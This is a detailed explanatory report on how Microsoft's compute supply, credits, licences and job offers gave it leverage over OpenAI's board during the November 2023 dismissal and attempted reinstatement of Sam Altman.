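# Microsoft's compute leverage in the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

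## OpenAI's board, its chief executive and Microsoft in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were due to leave. During those days, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft, by far its largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran OpenAI, but it owned the data centres in which OpenAI built and ran its models. The episode raises the question of how Microsoft affected who ran OpenAI without a vote, and how much of that effect came from the computers.

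### What compute is

In the AI industry, "compute" means the specialised chips and data centres that a lab needs to train and run AI models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. In training, a model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, and thousands of linked chips process text for weeks or months, changing the numbers until the model predicts the text well. The lab also needs chips for inference, which means using the finished numbers to calculate an answer each time a user types a question. A lab that loses its training chips cannot train its next model, and losing its inference chips would shut down its product and stop the revenue from it the same day. A copy of the model is little help on its own, because it is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable machines.

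Both uses are expensive. Altman has put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at more than $100 million, and a rough outside estimate from April of that year had ChatGPT costing $700,000 a day to run. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, cites both figures, and adds that OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres and could not easily move, because GPUs were scarce everywhere and its customers numbered in the tens of millions. (The daily figure now looks quaint. Leaked numbers from the writer Ed Zitron, which The Decoder reported, put inference at $3.77 billion for 2024, or about $10 million a day.)

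OpenAI was short of compute even while Microsoft was supplying it willingly. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, against OpenAI and Microsoft. The documents are a partial record, filed by Musk's side to support his claims. In a text message around the end of January 2023, Altman told Microsoft's chief executive that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, which was all it had capacity for, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The shortage persisted into November. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Replaces Sam Altman as CEO, Saying New Leadership Needed* mentions that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to the paid version three days before the firing because demand was straining the system.

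### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computers it needed, so they created a capped-profit company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The nonprofit kept control of the company through a mechanism that *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces step by step.

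The charity owned all of OpenAI GP LLC, which managed both a partnership, in which staff and outside investors held their interests, and an operating company below it. The partnership owned most of the operating company, and Microsoft owned the rest, a minority stake that Aprill and her co-authors put at 49 per cent. They also infer from OpenAI's tax filings that the charity's own share of the partnership was half or less. The charity controlled the business through OpenAI GP LLC's position as manager, so Microsoft could not have gained any of that control by buying a larger share.

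OpenAI's investors had agreed to capped returns. The earliest could earn up to 100 times what they put in, later ones less, and anything above the caps would go to the charity. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in the court record, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, played down the limit, noting that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that Microsoft would make its real money from selling cloud services. The operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which applied to a company in the same group, stated on its cover that the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that there might never be a profit.

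Microsoft had some formal rights. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, also among the court documents, certain "Major Decisions" needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it had a veto. But the charity's board chose the chief executive, and as Kahn pointed out at the time, no investor had a say in that choice.

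### The directors' powers and their duty

The board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors with no shares in the business. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, Sutskever sided with the three independents against Altman. Three other directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left earlier. Had they stayed, four votes would not have been a majority.

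The charity's bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, are attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a public filing with California's registry of charities. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. OpenAI's charity had no shareholders, and the bylaws made the directors its only "members", so nobody outside the board could remove a director. A majority of the members could remove a director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or warning the person concerned.

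The rules for dismissing the chief executive were slightly different. The board could dismiss any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's contract, and at a meeting it needed only a majority of the directors present. But every director was entitled to 48 hours' notice of a special meeting, even if the notice was given by telephone or email, and to act without a meeting, all the directors had to agree in writing. Read together, the rules allowed four of the six directors to dismiss Altman without giving notice or having him present. They could first remove Altman and Brockman as directors by written consent. As the only remaining directors, they could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent.

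That reading assumes that the 2016 text still applied in 2023, but there are signs that it had changed. The 2016 text makes the president the chief executive, but in 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive. It also allows at most seven directors, but the six in November 2023 and the three who had already left add up to nine. The basic point still holds. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk in 2026. According to Schizer, a simple majority of the charity's board could fire the chief executive until October 2025, and it now takes two thirds of the non-employee directors of the for-profit company.

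OpenAI's directors owed their duty to its mission. Directors of any corporation have fiduciary duties to act with care and in the corporation's interest instead of their own. In a business, that usually means looking after the shareholders. OpenAI's charter, its public statement of principles, says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". No court could easily apply that standard, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) asked what loyalty could mean for directors in that position. Aprill and colleagues give a more workable answer, which is that the directors owe their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. The founding certificate describes these purposes as supporting the development of AI technology that benefits the public. OpenAI accepted much the same formula in a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025), under which the directors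 owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

The directors had no legal duty to protect Microsoft's $13 billion commitment or the value of OpenAI employees' shares. They did have to consider whether a decision served the mission, and a charity can do little to build beneficial AI without staff and computers. Even a director who cared nothing for investors could therefore conclude that the board should give way, if refusing would leave OpenAI unable to do its work. Investors had no vote on the board's decision, but the legal structure could not stop them from changing its consequences.

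### Why the board dismissed Altman

The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement gave no other reason for his removal and no examples, so outsiders had very little to judge the decision by. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2023) thought the governance was a mess whether or not the decision was right. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

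The next day, after speaking to the board, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap wrote to staff that Altman's removal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's finances or safety practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Employees must have found this a weak reason to remove their chief executive.

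The complaints that came out later had more substance. Toner and McCauley testified that nobody had told them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that they found out from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. In testimony quoted by GeekWire, Toner said she was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed". In 2024 she also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. She said two executives had brought the directors accounts of "psychological abuse", with supporting screenshots. Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages in which they accused Altman of a pattern of lying to the board and to senior managers.

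Altman disputes the weight of at least the first of these. He says that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of technology that already existed and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he concedes that he probably sent no email about that particular release. In March 2024, a law firm's review for the new board found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the directors did not have to fire him, but this leaves open whether they had reason to.

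Many people at the time saw the firing as a fight over the speed of AI development, and they had some reason to. The New York Times reported that Sutskever feared Altman was bringing products to market too fast, and Altman and Toner had fallen out over a paper of hers which argued that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to hurry. But Toner denied that the board wanted to slow OpenAI down, and said the decision was about its ability to supervise the company. Aprill and colleagues think that directors with such worries were doing what the law required of them. They also think Altman had by then gathered so much power, inside the company and in Silicon Valley, that he was in charge rather than the board. If so, the board was already weak before Microsoft did anything.

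### Withholding compute, offering it, or staying neutral

The key people at Microsoft were Satya Nadella, the chief executive; Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer; and Brad Smith, the president and top lawyer. Nadella and Scott had been the main advocates of investing in OpenAI in 2019. In a dispute over OpenAI's leadership, the three could withhold Microsoft's compute from one side, offer it to the other, or stay neutral.

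Commentators first considered the possibility that Microsoft would withhold compute. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) called this an even bigger "trump card" than investors' power to pull their funding. Forbes, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Investors Plot Last-Minute Push With Microsoft To Reinstate Sam Altman*, described a plan by some investors to make the board's position untenable through a revolt of senior researchers, a possible lawsuit and "withheld cloud computing credits from Microsoft". Compute credits are investment in the form of a right to use the investor's cloud. *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reported during the crisis that a significant part of Microsoft's latest investment took this form, and that it came in instalments. Microsoft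 could therefore have made a milder threat, to delay the next instalment while leaving every server running.

Cutting off OpenAI's compute would have been a much cruder act, and it would have harmed everyone at the company, including staff who supported Altman. OpenAI might have sued under its contract, though Kahn thought Microsoft could do serious damage before the case reached court. A threat to withhold compute can work without being carried out, and directors may fear one that nobody has made. Outsiders therefore can't easily rule out that withholding played a part, even where the servers kept running.

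An offer of compute can influence a lab's researchers. A researcher who resigns from a leading lab in protest normally gives up access to thousands of chips, and in 2023 a new company would have had to wait for its own. If a compute owner promises machines to those who leave, they give up far less by resigning, and their threat to resign becomes easier to believe. The board then risks losing the laboratory when it had expected to lose one executive. Leverage is the power to change another party's decision by changing what happens if it refuses, and Microsoft could have had it without touching OpenAI's own supply of compute. "We want them to come to Microsoft," Nadella said of OpenAI's employees on the Monday after the firing. He explicitly offered only jobs, but an offer of AI research jobs from the owner of the cloud service Azure more or less implied the computers to do them with. Salaries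 and a promise to make good lost shares were also attractive, and separating their effects from that of compute takes some care.

A neutral compute owner keeps serving whoever legally runs the lab and does not take in people who leave. Neutrality in this sense favours the board, because the board has the legal right to decide and nobody has made it easier to defy. Microsoft came close to neutrality in one respect, by continuing to supply OpenAI. Lightcap told staff that Microsoft "remains fully committed" as an investor, and Nadella said he meant to stay in business with OpenAI even as he promised to hire its former chief executive.

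If several hundred researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have needed many GPUs, and Microsoft could not have given those same GPUs to OpenAI. Chips were so scarce that Microsoft could not have supplied both groups indefinitely.

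## How OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft's computers, 2016 to 2023

OpenAI first used Amazon's computers. When the founders announced the lab in December 2015, they listed Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, among its donors. Within hours, Nadella asked his team whether anyone had approached Microsoft, writing, "AWS seems to have sneaked in there." GeekWire found the message in the Musk court record, the source of most public information about the early deals.

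### Cheap compute with an easy exit

OpenAI's AWS contract, which gave it $50 million of computing for a commitment of $10 million, was up for renewal in September 2016. In late August Altman told Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, that he had negotiated "a $50 million compute donation" from Microsoft, spread over three years. He complained that Amazon had been difficult about terms, especially the marketing it wanted in return, and said its technology wasn't that good anyway. Musk, who thought slightly better of Nadella than of Jeff Bezos, had no objection. In November OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Azure would be OpenAI's primary cloud.

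Microsoft expected something in return for what Altman may have called a donation. In a slide deck from that August, its staff listed a "halo effect" for the launch of Azure's GPU service and a new audience of developers and start-ups. Nadella testified similarly in 2026, saying that Microsoft gave OpenAI reduced prices early on and expected promotional benefits in exchange, according to Quartz. OpenAI was a showcase customer, and either side could have ended the arrangement with little harm to itself.

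In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best human players of Dota 2, a competitive video game. Altman followed up in August, predicting "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost ruled out the deal. He liked the publicity, but wrote that he would not "take a complete bath to do it". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI contracted with Google for the project instead.

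Microsoft had very little leverage over OpenAI in 2017. When it refused to supply the machines, OpenAI got them from one of Microsoft's competitors and carried on.

By January 2018 the relationship was strained. Brett Tanzer, another Microsoft executive, had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside the company to sponsor a bigger deal, and he reported that OpenAI's people had been visiting Amazon's home city. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", which was fair, since one company's GPUs did much the same job as another's. Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Azure as it left, but he wasn't sure its goodwill was worth the price.

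### Money in return for exclusivity

Scott changed his mind because of Google's lead in training AI models. In June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far behind Microsoft was. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising, and they prevailed. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and gave it a commercial licence to its technology.

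The best public source on these contracts is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA spent 15 months considering whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, and it read both companies' internal documents. It blacked out many passages at the companies' request, including several about compute. The published text shows that under the 2019 terms only Microsoft could commercialise the technology that came out of the partnership. OpenAI gained some rights of its own in 2021.

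OpenAI's move to Azure took time because it had to adapt its services to run there. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inferred from changes in OpenAI's public code that the move was still going on in December 2020, 17 months after the deal. That gives some idea of how long it might have taken to leave Azure.

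Microsoft was also committing itself to OpenAI. In May 2020 it announced that it had built one of the world's five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers, with OpenAI and for OpenAI's exclusive use. Microsoft's engineers had designed the machine specifically to train OpenAI's models. The FTC staff thought that other developers might find it hard to adapt their own models to it, even if Microsoft later let them use it. That September, after reports that Microsoft had taken an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3, Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

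In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI. The public did not learn of the deal until January 2023. During the negotiations, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI was happy "to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

By 2022, a year before the crisis, the prospect of further investment was affecting what OpenAI worked on. Murati wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see OpenAI reach it to justify investing as much as $10 billion more. OpenAI expanded its sales team and built up its business for corporate customers. This evidence is second-hand, and a chief executive who wants more sales may find it convenient to attribute the target to an investor. The example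 also concerns sales, not who ran the company.

The $10 billion deal followed in January 2023, with a contract of about eight years. Microsoft agreed to build and deliver a series of supercomputers, which OpenAI agreed to buy. OpenAI also had to host all its models and services on Azure.

### How an investor pays in compute

A lab can spend compute credits only on the investor's cloud, whereas it can spend a cash investment on salaries, rent or a competitor's servers. Each time the lab trains a model or runs one for its users, the investor deducts the price from the lab's credit balance. The investor pays for the chips, buildings and electricity, but it keeps the chips and buildings afterwards. If it normally charges more than its costs, it spends less than $1 billion to provide $1 billion of credits.

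The FTC staff describe a similar arrangement, which they call "circular spending". In this version the investor does provide cash, but the lab commits to spending much of it on the investor's cloud, so that money returns to the investor as revenue. One unnamed cloud company in the FTC's study reasoned internally that it was taking little risk, because if the lab ran out of money, the company could resell the computing capacity or use it internally.

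Credits that the investor has not yet delivered give it more power than cash it has already paid. If the lab's directors do something the investor hates, the investor would have to sue to recover its cash, and the lab could keep spending the money with any supplier in the meantime. But the investor can withhold undelivered credits just by delaying them. The lab then has to sue while keeping its researchers employed and its customers served, and damages two years later would not make up for a training run it missed while its competitors completed theirs. The lab also can't use the credits to move to another cloud company, because no other company will accept them.

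A shortage of chips makes this worse for the lab. FTC staff cite developers who, in late 2023, reported waiting several months to rent AI chips on the major clouds. One said it was "literally not possible" to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. A lab's $1 billion of credits is therefore worth much more if it can use the machines this month than if it has to wait. The cloud company decides who gets the next batch.

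It is hard to establish how much of the investment Microsoft had delivered by November 2023. Albergotti reported the day after the firing that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the $10 billion. The New York Times' *How Microsoft's Satya Nadella Kept the 'Best Bromance in Tech' Alive* (2023) reported more cautiously that OpenAI had "most likely seen only a part" of the full $13 billion, and that the exact terms were unclear. Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) relied on Albergotti's report, so it is not separate confirmation.

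None of them gave a figure. "Wired" is also an unclear word for an investment made partly in credits, since OpenAI could have received little cash and still used a lot of computing. Microsoft's filings don't separate payments from promises. Even its report for the quarter to September 2024, which the FTC staff quote, gives only "total funding commitments of $13 billion", which covers both. The press accounts are still plausible, because it would be odd for Microsoft to have handed over everything ten months into an eight-year contract. A large part was probably outstanding, but nobody outside the two companies can say whether that was half or nine tenths.

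Fortune reported that OpenAI was earning about $80 million a month by then, and that it was unclear whether the company could survive without Microsoft's payments.

### Microsoft's levers on the eve of the firing

On 16 November 2023, the day before the board fired Sam Altman, Microsoft had several ways to put pressure on OpenAI, some with a much firmer legal basis than others.

Microsoft could physically slow or stop the servers on which OpenAI trained its models and ran ChatGPT, and its managers had at least thought about their position as a supplier. The CMA cites a Microsoft strategy document dated 25 August 2023, 12 weeks before the firing, as evidence of what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's supply of compute. The CMA redacted the key verb from the published text, but the passage is about how compute let Microsoft "exert significant pressure". Microsoft may not have had the legal right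 to stop the servers, however. It had contracted to deliver machines, and no public source mentions a clause that let it stop because it disliked a board decision. A breach of contract by OpenAI would have been the obvious legal excuse, but Albergotti reported that it was unclear whether the firing had breached OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

In *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, the semiconductor analysts Patel and Nishball (2023) estimated that one of OpenAI's next training sites, in Arizona, would hold more than 75,000 GPUs by the middle of 2024. They believed that Microsoft was on course to deliver far more than its contract required. If so, Microsoft could legally have cut OpenAI back to the contractual minimum and given the difference to someone else. This is an estimate by outsiders who had not published the contract terms, and they went beyond the evidence when they speculated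 that Microsoft's lawyers could claw back machines it had already delivered. Cutting future supply would not have immediately disrupted ChatGPT. It would have mattered most to the researchers planning the successor to GPT-4, who were free to leave.

Semafor's *How Satya Nadella won* (2023) pointed out that the exclusive-cloud clause barred OpenAI from taking its technology to the few other cloud companies big enough to train its models. The clause strengthened Microsoft's other levers, because OpenAI could no longer go to Google, as it had in 2017, but it did not entitle Microsoft to take anything away from OpenAI. If Microsoft had broken the contract by cutting off supply, OpenAI's lawyers would surely have argued that the clause no longer applied. Even if they had won, OpenAI would have faced a queue for chips and a long migration.

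Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Three people told The New York Times that it held copies of the source code for OpenAI's key systems and of the models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Microsoft could therefore have kept running the existing models if the partnership had collapsed, which reduced what it stood to lose in a dispute. But the licence gave it no power to make OpenAI's researchers produce another model. Microsoft also had the right to place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years of the 2023 agreement. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that Nadella acknowledged this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee.

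The licence also had an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in general. According to the CMA, OpenAI kept exclusive rights to AGI under the 2023 agreement. GeekWire, citing court documents, reported that until the contract changed in 2025, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Musk's lawyer argued at the trial that the 2023 terms had brought AGI within the licence, which is hard to reconcile with either account. The board therefore had some leverage over Microsoft in principle, but to use it in November 2023, the directors would have had to claim that OpenAI had already built AGI, and few people would have believed them.

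The veto over "Major Decisions" that Microsoft obtained in 2019 covered matters such as mergers. By 2023 the investors' agreement limited their votes to what the CMA calls typical financial investor protections. Microsoft could still prevent certain changes to the company it had invested in, but it could not block or demand the dismissal of a chief executive. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights."

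None of these levers gave Microsoft a say in who ran OpenAI. According to a footnote in the CMA's decision, the 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. It never did so, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Reid Hoffman sat on both boards for more than three years before leaving OpenAI's in March 2023, but he can't have been Microsoft's appointee if it never used the right.

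The CMA does not explain why Microsoft gave this up. The New York Times reported that Microsoft deliberately kept its stake just under 50 per cent, partly because it feared that majority ownership would attract antitrust scrutiny. It may have had the same worry about a board seat. A seat would have given Microsoft a voice on the board and perhaps some warning of Altman's removal, but might not have prevented it. Four votes would still have been a majority on a board of seven, so under the 2016 bylaws the same four directors could probably have removed Microsoft's director along with Altman and Brockman.

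Microsoft had influence over OpenAI even without a formal right. British merger law distinguishes control of a company's policy from "material influence", which is the ability to affect the policy without deciding it. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, then in September 2024 gave the CMA a list of five critical inputs that it described as potential levers for Microsoft. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring that needed Microsoft's agreement, so it had a reason to complain. The CMA reviewed internal documents from both companies and found that compute let Microsoft exert "a high degree of influence", though not control. The finding concerned OpenAI's commercial policy, such as its products and partners, and influence over that need not extend to the choice of chief executive.

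### What Microsoft stood to lose

Microsoft had also made itself dependent on OpenAI, a much smaller company, for the most valuable part of its product. In April 2022, as Microsoft was preparing to invest the $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier. Other manufacturers copied the computer, Microsoft sold its software to all of them, and most of the profit went to Microsoft.

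At the 2026 trial, GeekWire reported, he called the decision a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI researchers had to give up some of their scarce computing power. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he testified, and he described the result as "a massive dependency on OpenAI". This was why he insisted on access to the technology. He had an interest in stressing the risks, since Musk's lawyers were presenting the partnership as a windfall for Microsoft, but the email dates from before the launch of ChatGPT and long before the lawsuit.

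One cloud company told the FTC for its study that it could simply resell its machines, but it was referring to financial losses. Microsoft could have recovered some of the money it spent on GPUs, particularly during a shortage, but not the years its own researchers had gone without them. Microsoft had its own models, but by November 2023 it was using OpenAI's in nearly every product, from Bing to Office and the programming service GitHub, according to Semafor.

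In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, Smith put the potential return at $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. This was closer to a ceiling than a projection, as GeekWire calls it, because the cap on investors' returns would end Microsoft's share of the profits at $92 billion. The ceiling was also due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in under four years. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, calculated that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay all its investors up to their limits. A third of that would have gone to Microsoft and about 2 per cent to the nonprofit. Any return depended on OpenAI earning the profits first. When Musk's lawyer remarked that the deal was "not bad", Nadella retorted that the lawyer should also write down zero, or a negative number.

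If Microsoft had cut off OpenAI's compute in November 2023, Bing and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would probably have kept working, because Microsoft had its own copies of the models. But without a successor to GPT-4 from OpenAI, they would later have been stuck with the old model while Google and others released better ones. Microsoft would also have lost any chance of a return on its investment and OpenAI's spending on Azure, which Hood had expected to be worth far more than the capped return.

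OpenAI clearly stood to lose more from a break with Microsoft in the short term. But the board had good reason to doubt that Microsoft would cut off OpenAI's computing power, because so many of Microsoft's own products depended on OpenAI. Microsoft would have lost much less by moving some of the chips it had promised OpenAI to a new team of its own, if it could get OpenAI's researchers to join.

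## Five days in November 2023: firing, job offer and reinstatement

### Friday 17 November: the dismissal

On Thursday night the four directors told Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to run OpenAI temporarily, which gave her less than 24 hours to prepare. According to GeekWire, she called Nadella and Scott on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott told colleagues that weekend that she had sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". Nobody had consulted Microsoft, and the call came too late for it to have a real chance to argue.

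At noon Pacific time the directors fired Altman on a video call, and OpenAI announced it immediately. Sutskever then called Brockman to tell him that he had lost his seat on the board and his position as chair. The directors meant Brockman to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor also resigned. At a staff meeting that afternoon, Sutskever defended the dismissal and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

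Microsoft's public response on Friday evening was mild, much like that of a neutral compute owner. In the earliest post on the page *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), Nadella wrote that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI, with "full access to everything we need", and remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team". He was mostly reassuring customers, who had just attended a Microsoft conference with more than 100 product announcements. He did not mention Altman or criticise the directors, who could reasonably have taken the post as acceptance, since Microsoft was backing the chief executive they had just appointed.

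Nadella testified at the 2026 trial that he never got a specific explanation for the firing beyond the public statement about candour, GeekWire reported. The directors seem to have known little about what Altman was doing. He and Brockman spent Friday night planning a new AI company and discussing which colleagues to bring, according to a New York Times report cited by Oreskovic (2023) in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. By Saturday they were pitching it to investors. Scott wrote in his weekend email that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted the two men to express loyalty and say they would resign.

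### Saturday 18 November: "I have one idea"

At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free to talk. Altman replied that he was on a call with the board, which had dismissed him less than 20 hours earlier. "Good," Nadella wrote. "Call when done. I have one idea." Nadella did not explain the idea in the messages that GeekWire published, but it was probably the plan he sent Altman that evening.

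Microsoft had three plans, according to Charles Duhigg's account in The New Yorker that December. Its executives planned first to support Murati and work with her to get the board to reverse its decision, or at least explain it. If that failed, they would use Microsoft's leverage, including the billions it had pledged to OpenAI but not yet delivered, to get Altman reappointed and the directors replaced. As a last resort, they would hire Altman and his most talented colleagues. Duhigg's sequence fits the public events fairly well, although Microsoft was already preparing to hire them while the talks continued.

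Those talks nearly succeeded on the first day. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed "in principle" to resign and bring Altman back, but then wavered and let a 5 p.m. deadline pass. The deadline was meant to avert a mass resignation of staff, though Oreskovic noted that it was unclear whether anyone had left when it expired. That night Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, was still telling employees he was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would return.

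The timing matters for judging Microsoft's role because staff were threatening to leave in large numbers, and the directors were seriously considering giving way, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. On Saturday afternoon, people were talking about staff leaving for Altman's own start-up. It had no chips, and a researcher who followed him there would have taken a serious risk.

Microsoft was no longer neutral by then, at least in private. Fortune (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft was working with the investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global to reinstate Altman. The investors also wanted to replace the board and were considering possible directors, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. A person who knew Nadella's thinking told Albergotti that Nadella believed the directors had mishandled the dismissal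 and destabilised a key partner. Bloomberg, as cited by Kahn, reported that Nadella had told Altman he would support him whatever Altman did next.

At 8:25 p.m., more than three hours after the missed deadline, Nadella sent Altman a detailed message from Smith. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared to set up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., short for "responsible artificial intelligence". They could file the papers as soon as Washington state's company registration office opened on Monday morning. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and that it was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head". Altman answered "kk".

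The plan had so far taken only some of Microsoft's lawyers' time. The subsidiary did not yet legally exist, and Smith's wording left Microsoft free to drop the idea if Altman returned to OpenAI. Microsoft estimated that staffing the subsidiary with OpenAI's employees would have cost roughly $25 billion. In the passages that GeekWire quotes, Smith promised capital and unspecified support but gave no number of chips.

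Altman now had a far better fallback. He could negotiate on Sunday knowing that, if the talks collapsed, one of the world's largest companies would fund a laboratory for him. No published message suggests that the directors knew about the subsidiary that night. If they didn't, the offer could have made Altman less willing to compromise, but it couldn't yet have frightened the board.

### Sunday 19 November: failed talks and a new chief executive

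Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate. Altman posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge, with the comment, "First and last time I ever wear one of these." Executives including Kwon, Lightcap and Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, were pressing the directors to resign and reinstate Altman. By then the talks had reached an impasse over the board's make-up and role, according to people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Fortune (2023).

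Altman's return was nearly agreed in principle, so the argument was largely about who would supervise him afterwards. The executives wanted all the directors to leave. Under the plan Oreskovic described, Taylor and somebody from Microsoft would join a new board. If the directors had accepted it, Microsoft would have gained its first representative on the board, although Nadella said publicly that the company did not want a seat.

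Meanwhile, the directors looked for a chief executive who would take their side. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned them down. The board also approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a competing lab that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. This could have led to a merger, but Amodei refused to negotiate.

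Unlike any individual chief executive, Anthropic could have given the board several hundred people able to build large models if OpenAI's own staff left. It also had Amazon and Google as investors and cloud suppliers. But a merger would have taken months, and OpenAI's contracts still tied it to Azure. Microsoft's investor rights might also have let it block the deal. Even if Amodei had wanted to merge, the directors would have needed Microsoft's cooperation to make the merged company work.

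The directors eventually appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive, making him the third person to lead OpenAI in three days. He replaced Murati, whom the directors had also appointed and who had been planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. Replacing her stopped her from undoing their decision, but it also turned her against them, which is unlikely to have helped them with the staff.

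Nadella announced the job offer shortly before midnight on Sunday in San Francisco, less than seven hours before American stock markets opened. A copy of his post is timestamped 7:53 a.m. UTC on Monday, or 11:53 p.m. on Sunday Pacific time (Nadella, 2023). He began by repeating Microsoft's commitment to its partnership with OpenAI and said he looked forward to working with Shear. He then wrote that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead "a new advanced AI research team", and that Microsoft would move quickly "to provide them with the resources needed for their success".

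Nadella did not say what the resources were, how much he would provide or when. They could have included salaries, office space and engineers as well as chips, but AI researchers would have taken "resources" to include compute. Although he threatened nobody, the board was in much more danger than it had been an hour earlier.

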